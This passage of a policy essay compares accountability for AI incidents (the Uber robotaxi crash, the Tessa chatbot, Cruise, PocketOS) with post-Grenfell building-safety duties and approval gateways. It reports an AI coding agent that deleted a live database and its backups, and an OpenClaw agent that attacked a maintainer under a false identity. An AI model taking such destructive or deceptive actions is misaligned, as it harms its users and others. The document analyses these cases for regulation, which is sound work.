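Useful knowledge also stayed in one part of the division. Uber's trainers used motorised dummies to prepare drivers for pedestrians who crossed outside crosswalks, and the drivers told investigators that they often met such pedestrians. Uber's test cars had driven about 50,000 times along the route where Herzberg died. Yet the software had no way to predict that a pedestrian might cross outside a crosswalk, as she did.

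*How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster* (Efrati) reports that Robbie Miller, a manager in the testing-operations group, emailed the division's top executives five days before the crash to warn them that the software was dangerous and that backup drivers lacked proper training. In the same email, quoted by Fortune (2018), he wrote that cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage".

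The NTSB's figures partly support Miller. Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents with its cars in autonomous mode over about 18 months, or roughly two a month, but in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car. The email shows that somebody without the power to stop the tests had warned people who had it, so the problem was not simply ignorance. However, five days gave them little time to act.

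Government regulation also left a gap. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards for vehicles, while the states regulate drivers. A test car that drives itself under human supervision does not fit neatly into either category. NHTSA invited companies to submit safety self-assessments, but it did not require them or evaluate the ones it received. No federal standard required automatic emergency braking, so Uber did not violate one when it switched off Volvo's system.

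Arizona's governor had issued an executive order in 2015 that let companies test self-driving cars without applying. A second order, issued 17 days before the crash, required a written statement only from companies that tested cars with nobody inside. Uber always had someone inside, so it did not have to submit one. California already required companies to get a permit, train their drivers and test in controlled conditions first.

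| Party | What it knew | What it controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's engineers | How the software predicted paths and when it would brake | The software and its limits |
| Uber's operations managers | That some drivers used phones at the wheel | How many people sat in each car, and how often anyone checked the video |
| Volvo | That its emergency braking would be off during tests | Whether Uber could switch it off |
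| The safety driver | That she had to watch the road and take over | The steering and brakes, if she was looking |
| Arizona | That companies were testing, but little about how they managed the risk | Whether they could use its roads |
| NHTSA | What companies chose to send it | Federal vehicle standards |

Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day, and Arizona's governor suspended the company's permission to test a week later. By the time Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh in December 2018, it had moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on which braking system should take priority. So the conflict that had justified switching off Volvo's braking took at most nine months to solve. Uber also put a second employee back in each car, installed cameras that sounded a chime when the driver looked away, and set up a separate safety department. According to Uber's own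 simulation, its newer software would have recognised Herzberg in time to prevent the crash. Arizona still had not changed its requirements when the NTSB finished its report, so other companies could test there as Uber had.

The NTSB gave the driver's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It listed as contributing factors Uber's weak risk assessment and supervision, Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's own decision to cross there. Uber settled with Herzberg's family (Meyer, 2019). An Arizona prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" against Uber (Wamsley, *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*). Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, but she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation. Her lawyer told the court that a crash had been inevitable with only one employee in the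 car.

### The Tessa chatbot

Uber at least employed nearly everyone whose decisions mattered. Tessa depended on three organisations, and they still disagree about what happened.

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, began offering the chatbot Tessa on its website in February 2022 to visitors at risk of developing an eating disorder. With funding from NEDA, researchers at several universities, including Washington University in St. Louis and Stanford, had written Tessa's conversations. X2AI, a company later renamed Cass, supplied and ran the software. NEDA paid nothing for this service, according to The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023).

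The researchers chose a rule-based program, which replies from a stock of prewritten answers, because they did not trust AI to write its own replies to this group. The prewritten answers also caused trouble. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) reports that Tessa once asked a user to name a small healthy-eating goal. The user answered "Don't eat", and Tessa told her to pat herself on the back.

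The team found such exchanges by reading the transcripts. Seven reviewers went through the conversations at least once a month for six months, covering about 52,000 comments from 2,409 users. This took no more than 60 hours in total, which is little time for a check of this kind. By the later months, the reviewers were finding only minor errors.

Some of the faults came from changes to the program. After a new reminder went out across the system in January 2020, for example, users could not make Tessa stop messaging them. Other faults came from X2AI's wider platform. When a user wrote that negative conversations about her body were "only hurting myself", the platform's crisis module took over and asked whether she was thinking of suicide. Chan and colleagues concluded that regular review should continue after a chatbot was finished, since any later change might introduce a problem. They also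 advised developers to track every change and agree clear expectations with their technology partner.

They published this advice in January 2022. Later that year Cass added a generative AI feature to its chatbots, including Tessa, that let them write new answers. Michiel Rauws, the head of Cass, told The Wall Street Journal that his company had acted within its contract with NEDA. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that nobody had consulted the charity and that it had thought the original program was still running.

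The change became public in May 2023, after news reports that NEDA was closing its telephone helpline drew attention to the chatbot. Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had had an eating disorder herself, tried it. Tessa told her that she could lose one to two pounds a week by eating no more than 2,000 calories a day and 500 to 1,000 fewer than she burned. According to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), NEDA took Tessa down less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent the organisation screenshots.

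Rauws said that Cass had restricted the feature to authoritative sources and added disclaimers to its answers. Even if it had, that would not have helped much. Advice to lose a pound or two a week is unremarkable for the general public, as Maxwell herself pointed out, but it can feed an eating disorder. To see the danger, someone had to know both that Tessa was now writing its own answers and how those answers would affect its users. Cass knew about the feature and the researchers understood the users, but nobody seems to have had the job of bringing them together before the feature went live.

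The researchers apparently learned of the change from its effects. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, one of the designers, looked at Maxwell's screenshots and guessed that there had been a bug or that someone had turned on "some ChatGPT-like functionality", according to Scripps News. The accounts also conflict about earlier warnings:

| Question | NEDA | Cass | The designers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who agreed to the generative feature? | NEDA was never told and would have refused | The contract covered it | It was not part of their design |
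| Where did advice in October 2022 to avoid "unhealthy" snacks come from? | NEDA passed on the complaint | The prewritten script, not generative AI | Not from anything they wrote |
| Did the feature produce an unsuitable answer earlier in 2023? | Thompson does not know which event Cass means | Yes, and NEDA reported it | No public answer |

In the second disagreement, the operator, supplier and designers could not agree months later on who had written the snack advice, even though it was simple text on a website used by vulnerable people. If Rauws is right about the third, NEDA had already seen an answer from the generative feature and somebody there had complained about it, but its chief executive had not realised that the program had changed.

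Nearly all the evidence about the upgrade comes from interviews with people who had reason to blame one another, and the contract would settle more questions than any of their statements. The points they agree on are safer to rely on. All accept that Tessa began as a program with prewritten answers, and Cass and NEDA agree that Cass later added a generative feature. Neither Michigan Public nor The Wall Street Journal identified the company that had trained the model behind that feature, so there may have been a fourth organisation that did not know its model was reaching people at risk of eating disorders.

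*Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* questions whether even the original was truly rule-based, because it used an AI algorithm to judge the tone of users' messages. Chan and colleagues had themselves called it a hybrid. But the algorithm only helped select among replies people had written, whereas the later feature could produce replies nobody had read. The clinical trial that supported Tessa had tested the first kind of program, so its results could not be relied on for the second.

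NEDA and Cass both apologised. NEDA said that Tessa would stay offline until it and the researchers had checked all of its content again.

### The Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco

The Cruise case suggests that responsibility can be lost within one company as well as between companies. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), developed its own driving software, ran its own fleet and operated the taxi service, so it was developer, integrator and operator at once.

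On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and drove off. The collision threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her too. Cruise describes this second collision as unavoidable. The car's software then misclassified the frontal collision as a side impact and pulled the car forward about 20 feet with the woman underneath.

Pulling over is dangerous when the car has just hit a person and its software has not located her, though it may be sensible after a minor scrape, because a car stopped in a traffic lane is a hazard. Whoever approved the manoeuvre needed to decide how much certainty to require from the software before the car could move. Less public evidence exists about that decision than about the days after the crash, because Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its response.

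Quinn Emanuel found that some employees knew about the dragging but did not tell the colleagues who had to explain the crash to regulators the next day. Those colleagues found out while watching the video with state and federal officials (Axios, *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident*, 2024). Even then, Cruise did not correct what it had told the press and public. Its leaders were preoccupied with making clear that another driver had caused the first collision, which was true but left out the part Cruise was responsible for.

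An obviously important fact thus did not get from one group of Cruise employees to another within a day, even though they all worked for the same company. But it was at least clear which company had to answer for the car, and unlike with Tessa, there was no separate vendor or charity to blame.

Oversight was more divided. California's Department of Motor Vehicles issued the permits for driverless cars, the state's Public Utilities Commission regulated the taxi service, and NHTSA was responsible for vehicle safety. Cruise therefore had to explain the same crash to several agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, according to software engineer Luu's summary of the Quinn Emanuel report. Smart Cities Dive reported that by January the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission had also opened investigations. That month Cruise,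 which had already offered to settle the Public Utilities Commission's case, told the commission that the law firm's report was public (Cruise, 2024).

*GM admits to ‘numerous’ failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle* (Welch, 2024) reports that GM blamed poor leadership at Cruise and that the law firm described executives who took an adversarial approach to regulators. The firm's report runs to 195 pages and quotes internal discussions at length, so it is much more informative than an ordinary company statement, but it is still a company's account. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, noted that the firm's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that the report covers Cruise's internal discussions in detail but leaves out GM's entirely. It therefore shows how Cruise's managers behaved, but hardly anything about what GM knew or could have stopped.

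### The PocketOS database

In the last case, in April 2026, an AI coding agent took nine seconds to delete the live database of PocketOS, a software company, along with its backups. Cursor, which makes programming tools, built the agent, and it ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Railway, a hosting company, ran the servers that held the database. The agent deleted it using a Railway access token, a string of characters that a program uses instead of a password.

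Each company controlled part of what made the loss possible. Anthropic trained the model, and Cursor built the tool that turned the model's output into actions. Railway decided what its tokens could do and how it stored backups. PocketOS chose to use the agent and was in the best position to limit what the agent could reach. Any of the last three could probably have prevented the loss, for example by requiring a person to confirm the deletion of a live database or by keeping a backup that the same token could not delete.

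Backups protect a company from losing its main copy, so letting one token destroy both defeats much of their purpose. People have long made mistakes of this kind, but an agent makes them faster. Nobody watching could realistically have understood what was happening and intervened within nine seconds, so any effective check had to be in place before the agent started.

Railway later recovered the data, so the harm was much smaller than it first appeared. The data must have survived in some form that the token could not destroy. PocketOS's customers were still depending on a safeguard that neither the agent nor its user had put in place.

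The evidence for this case is weaker than for the others. PocketOS's founder gave an account, but was also a customer with a grievance against suppliers. The agent's explanation deserves even less weight. A language model asked why it did something generates a plausible answer from the conversation so far, which need not match the process that led to the action. It may readily say it broke a rule if the question implies that it did. Logs of the commands the agent sent, and of the permissions attached to the token, are far better evidence.

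### Three questions to ask of each remedy

The remedies from building safety can only be judged against particular decisions. "Uber should have been safer" is no use for this purpose, whereas "Uber should not have removed the second employee while Volvo's braking was off" is specific enough to test. In each incident there is at least one such decision, and one fact that might have changed it if the right person had known it:

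| Incident | Decision that mattered | When it had to be right | Fact that somebody lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | To rely on a single driver with other safeguards missing | Autumn 2017, when the second employee left the cars | How little protection remained once all the changes were in place |
| Tessa | To let generative AI answer people at risk | 2022, before the feature went live | That Tessa no longer used only prewritten answers |
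| Cruise | To let a car pull over after hitting someone | Before the cars carried passengers | That the software could mistake a frontal collision for a side impact |
| PocketOS | To let one token delete both the database and its backups | Before the agent started work | Probably, how much the token could do |

These entries involve some judgement. For example, someone who thinks Uber's main error was its pedestrian software would look for an earlier decision. The Cruise case also has a second missing fact, the dragging itself, which employees needed when they briefed regulators the next day.

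For each incident, there are then three questions:

1. Would a named duty-holder have had both the duty and the power to act?
2. Would a gateway have come before the decision that mattered?
3. Would a record have put the missing fact before someone who could use it?

The first question has two parts because neither is enough alone. Miller cared enough about safety at Uber to write to its executives, but he could not stop the tests. Volvo could have refused to let Uber switch off its cars' automatic braking, but it had no clear duty to protect pedestrians from Uber's tests.

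For the second question, when an approval comes matters as much as whether there is one. California required permits for driverless cars, so Cruise had passed a kind of gateway before its car hit anyone. Tessa had been tested in a clinical trial, but Cass added the generative feature afterwards. An approval helps only if it comes before the decision in question and the regulator examines that decision.

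On the third question, a record passes only if it would have reached someone who understood it and could still change the outcome. Hardly anyone watched Uber's video of its drivers looking at their phones. Cruise had video of the dragging, but the employees who briefed regulators first saw it in the meeting.

Answers to the three questions are fairer if they use only what people knew, or could easily have found out, when they made the decision, because hindsight makes it easy to answer yes to all of them. Even a fair yes does not prove that the remedy would have worked, since Rydon had the duty and the power to finish the fire strategy at Grenfell but did not. A no is more conclusive, because a remedy that would not have reached the decision could not have changed it.

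## Named duty-holders and their duties

The law names a duty-holder so that whoever must control a risk also has the power to control it. Hackitt proposed a fixed set of roles that depend on one another, from the first appointment until after people move in. Most of the firms at Grenfell already had duties of some kind, so a longer list of duties would have been a minor reform.

### From the client to the accountable person

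Under the old Building Regulations, the person carrying out the work was generally responsible. On a large project that could mean almost any firm on the site, and Hackitt found that nobody could easily tell who was accountable. She took the roles she proposed from the site-safety rules, known as CDM. The client, the principal designer and the principal contractor have the main duties, and ordinary designers and contractors work under them.

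The client's duties come first because it pays for the project. It must appoint a principal designer and a principal contractor with the right skills, give them enough time and money to do the work safely, and set up a system for keeping safety information. The principal designer then works out how the building will meet the safety requirements, makes sure the people helping it are competent, and compiles the plans that go to the regulator.

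Once building starts, the principal contractor takes over most of the coordination. It writes a plan for keeping the work within the regulations, gets the other contractors to cooperate and makes sure they record changes. The other contractors and the designers keep their own duties. If someone alters the design on site, the client should be able to trace the change through the principal contractor to the firm that made it.

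When the work is complete, the principal contractor leads in showing that it complies. The principal designer also signs, if still involved, and the client signs to confirm that, to the best of its knowledge, the work meets the safety requirements. A client that knows it must sign has a reason to ask questions during the work. Hackitt thought more clients might hire a clerk of works, an inspector who watches the site on the client's behalf.

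The words "if still involved" leave a gap, because a designer can leave halfway through. The 2023 regulations that put most of this into law partly close the gap by giving a principal designer who leaves early 28 days to send the client a written account of the arrangements it made. Exova wrote no such account when it gradually stopped working on the Grenfell project, but the new rule would not have applied to it because it was a fire engineer.

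The 2023 regulations cover nearly all building work in England and reuse the role names from CDM, which has caused some confusion. Wustemann (2026), in *CDM 2015*, quotes Paul Nash, who served on Hackitt's review, as saying that the two sets of duties need very different skills. The CDM duties protect the people building a tower, while the 2023 duties protect the people who will live in it. The same firm can be principal designer under both, but it needs a separate appointment for each.

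When people move into a high-rise block, the duty passes to an accountable person. Under the Building Safety Act 2022, this is whoever owns the shared parts of the building or has to repair them. If a block has several accountable persons, the one responsible for the structure and outside walls is the principal accountable person. The principal accountable person must register the building before anyone moves in and write a safety case report. Every accountable person must assess the risk of fire spreading or the structure failing in its part of the building, and take all reasonable steps to control it.

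An accountable person can pay a managing agent to do this work but keeps the duty. At Grenfell, the duty would presumably have fallen on the council as owner, even though the TMO managed the tower. Accountable persons are usually organisations, and the government dropped a plan to make them appoint a named building safety manager.

### What happened on building sites after 1995

Hackitt recommended these roles because she believed CDM had already worked. She credited it with changing the culture on building sites and noted that deaths and injuries had fallen over the same period.

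The trade magazine Building compared figures from the year before the rules took effect with the latest available on their fifth anniversary. Construction deaths had fallen from 88 to 70, and the death rate among employees from 6.9 to 4.4 per 100,000. But the rate among self-employed workers had stayed about the same, and reported major injuries had risen from 2,627 to 4,619.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) told the magazine that employers had become more honest about reporting accidents. Its research suggested that they reported 46% of accidents in 1994–95 and 55% in 1997–98. Better reporting would explain a rise of about a fifth, but major injuries rose by three-quarters. A wider definition of "major" from 1996–97 must account for some of the rest, but nobody can say how much. The injury figures from those years are therefore of little use as evidence either way.

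The longer record is more encouraging. In the year to March 2026, 25 construction workers died, or 1.23 per 100,000, as Clark reports in *Construction deaths halve in two years*. That is a large improvement on the 1990s, even allowing for the fact that rates then covered employees separately.

The fall in construction deaths had several possible causes. In *One Death is too Many*, a report to the government on why construction workers were still dying, Donaghy (2009) called the fall since the early 1990s an important achievement. She credited it partly to two influential reports on how the industry worked, by Sir Michael Latham and Sir John Egan, and to a summit that the deputy prime minister called in 2001. The economy matters too, since deaths tend to rise as a recession ends. Deaths also fell across all industries, from 495 in 1981 to 217 in 2005/06 and 126 in 2025/26, according to HSE's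 *126 workers died in work-related incidents in 2025/26*, even though most of those workplaces never had a principal designer.

Short-term changes are even harder to interpret, because construction deaths fell from 51 to 25 in the two years to March 2026 while the rules stayed the same. HSE's *Construction statistics in Great Britain, 2025* (2025) shows the death rate falling over the long term and then beginning to flatten. The rate averaged 1.92 per 100,000 over the five years to March 2025, still about 4.8 times the rate for all industries.

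CDM applied to the whole industry at once, so researchers had no comparison group of similar sites without it. The best statistical evidence for CDM may be more recent. Wustemann reports that the rate of self-reported injuries among construction workers fell by almost a fifth between 2015 and 2025, while the rate for the whole economy did not. The fall came even though inspectors had far fewer resources, but he still calls CDM's contribution "debatable". The HSE, which enforces CDM itself, concluded in its latest review that the duty-holder roles had helped coordination but that gaps remained, according to Construction Management's *CDM 2015 ‘remains fit for purpose’, concludes HSE review*.

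The history of the "planning supervisor" role may be more instructive for AI than the death rate. The original rules required clients to appoint a planning supervisor to coordinate safety. Five years later, *Building* found that clients were making the appointment late, designers were avoiding their responsibilities and contractors resented the paperwork. The supervisors had widely different ideas of what the job involved.

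HSE research in 2003 found that clients and designers still gave too little thought to safety and that people treated key documents as a paper exercise, according to O'Reilly's *Pre-2007 research by the HSE into construction accidents*. Revised rules in 2007 replaced the planning supervisor with a "CDM co-ordinator". People in the industry told researchers that practice then improved and that the cost was worthwhile, according to Construction Law's *CDM is money well spent*. But in 2015, after twenty years of relying on a separate co-ordinator, the government abolished that role too and divided its work between the principal contractor, who controls the site, and a new principal designer, who controls the design.

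The new duties towards residents will take much longer to judge. Enough people die on building sites each year for a trend to show, but fires like Grenfell's are so rare that a decade without one would be very little evidence that the duties work.

### When everyone knows which company was responsible

There is no official count of deaths and injuries from AI like the one for construction. The closest equivalent is the AI Incident Database, whose editors collect news reports of harm or near harm involving AI. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, used it to study who answers for such incidents. They downloaded 962 incidents and 4,743 related reports in March 2025.

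For each incident, the database lists a developer, which produced all or part of the system, and a deployer, which was responsible for the system in use and may be an operator or an integrator. The researchers sorted the incidents by whether the database identified each party and whether the two were the same. They counted a party listed as an "unknown hacker", for example, as unknown. They also labelled the victims, using categories such as users, members of the public, organisations and nature.

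The database listed both the developer and the deployer for 71.5% of incidents. In almost 45%, one organisation was both. It listed neither for 9.4%, and most of those incidents involved deepfakes (AI-made images, recordings or videos that imitate real people).

Since 2023 the editors have also tagged reports that contain a response from whoever built or used the system. Richards and colleagues found 163 tagged reports (the paper says 64 in one place, but its percentages fit 163) covering 48 incidents, and read all 638 reports on those incidents. Most of the tags were wrong. Only five of the tagged reports were official statements that a developer or deployer had volunteered. The others were remarks to journalists and regulators, or reactions from victims, politicians and other people who had not caused the harm.

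Some of the remarks passed the blame to another company. When critics accused *Sports Illustrated* of publishing AI-generated articles under invented authors' names, its publisher said a supplier had assured it that humans wrote the articles. A tool for predicting sepsis made far more errors in a hospital than advertised, and its developer said customers could tailor it to their own practice.

The study's main finding is that incidents with an identifiable company behind them did not show more accountability. Incidents in which one organisation was both developer and deployer made up 45% of the database but only 33% of the incidents with responses. Incidents with no identifiable developer or deployer made up 9.4% of the database but 29% of those with responses.

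These comparisons are weaker than they look, because chance could easily produce the gap between a third of 48 incidents (16) and 45% of them (about 22). The figure for unidentified companies also partly reflects the tagging, since if nobody knows who built or used a system, any "response" has to come from someone else. For example, one of the largest sets of responses, recorded after fake nude images of girls circulated at a New Jersey high school, describes what parents, the school and lawmakers did.

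A smaller finding by Richards and colleagues bears more directly on supply chains. When a product that another business had built on a large technology company's language model went wrong, they found no response from the large company. Such companies did respond in similar incidents where they ran the chatbot themselves. The researchers suggest that selling models through third parties may have reduced the pressure on the companies that make them.

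Companies seemed to respond more fully under legal pressure. The study found responses to seven incidents in which one organisation both developed and deployed the system and users were harmed. In three of them, authorities had held the company to account, in some cases under existing trading or data laws. In the others, the response was mostly limited. Who was harmed may matter as well. Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot Tay sent racist messages to the public, but began an official investigation within a month of an incident that harmed another organisation.

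The percentages don't represent AI harm in general, because the reports are almost all in English and come mainly from news outlets, which favour surprising and controversial events. A handful of people, including past and present editors, submitted hundreds of reports each. Richards and colleagues acknowledge these limits and rely on comparing similar incidents. Because they studied public statements, they may also have missed faults that companies fixed quietly. Their evidence is a reason to doubt that publicity can replace a legal duty, but it shows little about how companies would behave under one.

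### Who has the duty under existing law

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, defines the roles closest to those in construction. Its "provider" is the organisation that puts an AI system on the market under its own name, and its "deployer" is the operator. An integrator is usually the provider of its own product. The developer of the underlying model has separate duties, which include documenting the model and giving information to the companies that build on it.

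The main duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The provider must manage the system's risks, test and document it, and design it so that people can oversee it. Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, monitor the system and keep its logs. A deployer with reason to think the system is dangerous must stop using it. Reed and colleagues call this last duty absolute. Most of the deployer's other duties require it to have good procedures but not to guarantee that nobody will be harmed.

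Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider if it puts its own name on an existing high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. For example, a recruitment firm that turns a general-purpose chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants takes on all the provider's duties for that tool. The original provider must give the firm the necessary information and technical help, unless it had clearly said that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

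A great advantage of this rule is that someone always counts as the provider. But the provider may be a company that cannot do the job well, as was probably true of the recruitment firm, and the original provider can avoid having to help that company by adding a sentence to its terms. The rule also covers only high-risk systems. The landlord's repairs assistant is probably not high-risk under the Act, although it can leave a tenant with a smouldering socket for three weeks. The duties for high-risk systems are also among the last parts of the Act to take effect.

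Data protection law is simpler, placing the main duty on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. Reed and colleagues describe a case in which the Dutch tax authority's automated scoring marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate. The Dutch regulator rejected this because an organisation that chooses to use such a system is responsible for what it does with the results.

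Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also makes one organisation responsible for how a self-driving car drives. Before the car can legally drive itself on public roads, this "authorised self-driving entity", typically the car's manufacturer or software developer, must show that it is reputable, financially sound and competent. If the car travels without anyone inside who could take over, a licensed operator has duties as well. The Act makes it a crime for these companies to withhold safety information or give false information, which would have been relevant to how Cruise dealt with its regulators. As of 2025, the government planned to bring the Act fully into effect in the second half of 2027, so there are no results yet.

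The Act also protects the person in the driver's seat, whom the state generally cannot prosecute for how the car drives itself, though they must take over when the car signals them to. This deals with what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls the "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human absorbs the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the company and its technology.

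Rafaela Vasquez, the only person convicted over the Tempe crash, is a partial example because, although others had made her the last safeguard, she could still have braked. The British law would probably not have protected her, because a test car that relies on a safety driver does not yet count as self-driving under the Act.

Construction has a harsher version of the same problem. Donaghy found that courts could be tempted to put more of the responsibility on a dead worker, whose role was often clearer than those of the principal contractor and the many other firms on site. But sometimes the company is blamed instead of the nearest person. Richards and colleagues note that when Tesla cars on Autopilot kept hitting parked emergency vehicles, some journalists blamed Tesla for selling an unfinished product.

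British financial regulation places duties on individual executives as well as on firms. A parliamentary commission found in 2013 that top bankers had avoided accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Since 2016, under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, banks have had to state in writing what each senior manager is responsible for, and most other financial firms now must do the same. Regulators can penalise a manager who did not take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area.

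An executive who buys in an AI model is in a similar position to the former chief information officer of the bank TSB. In 2018 TSB moved to a new computer system, and many customers could not get into their accounts. A regulator later fined the officer more than £80,000 because he had not taken reasonable steps to supervise the supplier. It is fairer to hold him responsible than Vasquez because he had much more power. He could demand better evidence from the supplier or advise the board to wait.

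Financial regulators have not settled how far this applies when an AI system acts by itself. According to Reed and colleagues, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) at first seemed unlikely to accept an AI system's autonomy as an excuse, but a 2026 review for the FCA left the matter to future reform. They also report that Ofcom, the communications regulator, reviewed the first year of risk assessments under the Online Safety Act and found that many companies had not clearly identified who was responsible for the assessments, which suggests why it helps to name a person.

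### A lead duty-holder for an AI system

A similar law for AI could require each finished system to have one lead duty-holder, with a named senior manager to answer for it. The other parties would have narrower duties. The integrator would normally be the lead, because it chooses the model, writes the instructions and decides what the product can do. A developer that sells its own finished product would be the lead, and so would an operator that puts together a system for its own use.

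In doubtful cases, the operator could name the lead in writing before it starts using the system. If the operator named nobody, it would have the duty itself. Similarly, under CDM, a client who fails to appoint a principal designer or principal contractor may take on the responsibilities of that role, as Wustemann explains.

| Party | Its duty | In the repairs example |
|---|---|---|
| Lead, usually the integrator | Make sure the whole system is safe enough for its purpose | Test whether the assistant notices danger in short, calm messages |
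| Developer | Test the model for general weaknesses, disclose them and warn customers before changing it | Tell the software firm how reliably the model judges urgency |
| Infrastructure supplier | Keep the service secure and limit how much damage one fault or stolen password can do | Keep a copy of the repair records that the assistant cannot delete |
| Operator | Explain how it will really use the system, monitor the results and stop if they are unsafe | Have staff check a sample of the messages marked "routine" |

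In a building, the main duty passes from the builders to the owner when people move in. An AI product has no such handover, because the integrator and developer can keep changing it for years. The lead would therefore need to keep its duty as long as it can change the system. The landlord is more like a client and an accountable person combined.

No client commissions a general-purpose model, so its developer cannot show that it is safe for a purpose no one has thought of yet. That is a good reason to attach the lead duty to the finished product, although a small integrator must then answer for a much larger company's model.

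The FCA gets around this problem in finance by requiring firms that outsource important computing to make sure the supplier tells them about significant developments, cooperates with the regulator and gives access to data and premises. Reed and colleagues report that this has encouraged suppliers to offer special terms to financial firms. But banks are valuable customers, and a firm that writes software for landlords probably couldn't get suppliers to accept the same demands. It would gain more from a law that puts duties directly on the model's developer. The UK has begun to do this in finance, where the Treasury can now designate suppliers whose failure might threaten the financial system. Reed and colleagues expect the few largest model developers to become candidates for designation.

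Duties are harder to assign for open-weight models, because anyone can download one and run it on their own computers. The developer cannot see who is using the model or withdraw a bad version, so a duty to monitor customers would be pointless. The developer can still test the model before release and publish the results. After release, the duty has to fall on whoever builds a product with the model.

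Sometimes nobody can find the person running an AI agent. Nguyen and colleagues discuss an incident involving OpenClaw, the free agent software, in which an agent attacked the maintainer of an open-source project who had rejected its code. The agent used an invented human identity, and the person running it remained unknown. A law on duty-holders cannot help unless investigators can trace the operator.

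Giving one party the lead might also encourage the others to relax, as Artelia did when it left the Grenfell fire strategy to Rydon. Hackitt tries to prevent this by leaving every designer and contractor with a duty of its own. Many clients still think they can transfer their responsibility by contract. Evans, a construction lawyer, points out in *CDM 2015 review* that CDM has never allowed this in any absolute sense.

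The lead's influence also has limits. Donaghy cites research which found that when large companies pressed their suppliers to improve safety, the benefits seldom went beyond the first level of suppliers. There was more evidence that pressure over prices and deadlines reached the levels below. An integrator might persuade a developer to share its test results, but would probably have little effect on the company that labelled the developer's data.

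Reed and colleagues argue that duties should be divided among the parties according to each one's contribution to the risk, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. The organisation that uses the AI system, whose activity the law regulates, would remain primarily responsible. This arrangement suits the banks and online platforms they studied, which have lawyers and compliance staff, much better than it suits a landlord or a small charity.

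The four tests are a good guide to what each party's duty should contain, but they would be a poor way to choose the lead because they can point to different parties. In the repairs example, the developer knows most about the model, the landlord knows most about the tenants, and the software firm has most control over the assistant. If the parties had to weigh all four tests to decide who was responsible, each could sincerely conclude that another party was. Under a fixed rule, the wrong party will sometimes be the lead, but everyone will know who the lead is before anything goes wrong.

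Reed and colleagues also point out that a company may prefer not to know about a risk, since careful monitoring produces evidence that a regulator can use against it. The lead would therefore need a duty to look for problems as well as deal with those it notices.

### Duty and power in the four incidents

The first test is whether a named duty-holder would have had both the duty and the power to prevent each incident.

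Hackitt's remedy of naming a duty-holder would have suited Uber, because the company controlled the software, the staffing and the use of Volvo's braking system. Uber's head of operations was responsible for safety, but only as one duty among several. A senior manager with a written duty for the safety of the tests could have refused to remove the second employee from the test cars while Volvo's braking system was off.

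The answer is also yes for Tessa, provided Cass was the lead. Cass could have held back the generative feature until someone who understood eating disorders had tested it. If NEDA had been the lead, it would have had the duty to stop the change but, by its own account, would not have known about it.

Cruise was already the only company responsible for its cars and fully controlled how they behaved after a collision, so naming it as a duty-holder would have added little. A named manager with a duty to give regulators accurate information might have helped the next day, because that person would have had a strong reason to ask colleagues what the car had done.

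In the PocketOS case, a lead would have solved only part of the problem. Cursor, as the integrator, could have built in a confirmation step, which would probably have prevented this incident. But unless Railway had its own duty over tokens and backups, the next customer to lose control of a token could have lost everything in the same way, with or without an AI agent.

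## Approval gateways before building, release and use

A company can neglect a safety duty for years before anyone notices. A gateway shortens that time by requiring the duty-holder to prove at a fixed point that it has done the work. If it cannot, the project stops. English law now has three gateways for higher-risk buildings. The Building Safety Regulator defines these as buildings at least seven storeys or 18 metres tall that contain two or more homes or are hospitals or care homes.

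### The three gateways for a tall building

In July 2025, Hackitt summed up Gateway 1 as "Tell me what you plan to build" (House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2025). This gateway is part of the application for planning permission. The applicant submits a statement about fire safety on the site, the regulator gives advice, and the local planning authority decides. Construction cannot go ahead without permission. At this stage a reviewer can see that fire engines could not reach the building, or that a tall block has only one staircase. Few applicants have settled the cladding details by then, so Gateway 1 would probably not have caught the panels at Grenfell.

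Gateway 2 is the most demanding. Before work starts, the applicant must show the regulator the design and explain how it deals with fire and structural safety. In *Gateway approvals*, Ben Oram (2026), who works for an architecture firm, lists the people who judge an application: a case officer, a building inspector, and engineers for structure, fire and building services. They also consider who will live in the building, since residents of sheltered housing may need help to get out.

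Under Gateway 2, nobody may start building until the regulator approves. The rule also covers major work on existing buildings, so it would have applied to the Grenfell refurbishment. A competent reviewer would have noticed that Exova's analysis of external fire spread was missing and that the plans gave no details of the insulation. The council's surveyor could have noticed both as well, but rejecting the application would have stopped the work only under Gateway 2.

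At Gateway 3, when the work is finished, the applicant must show that it built what the regulator approved, explain any changes and show that the building is still safe. Nobody may move in before the regulator issues a completion certificate. That ban has less force in a refurbishment like Grenfell's, where the residents lived in the tower throughout the work.

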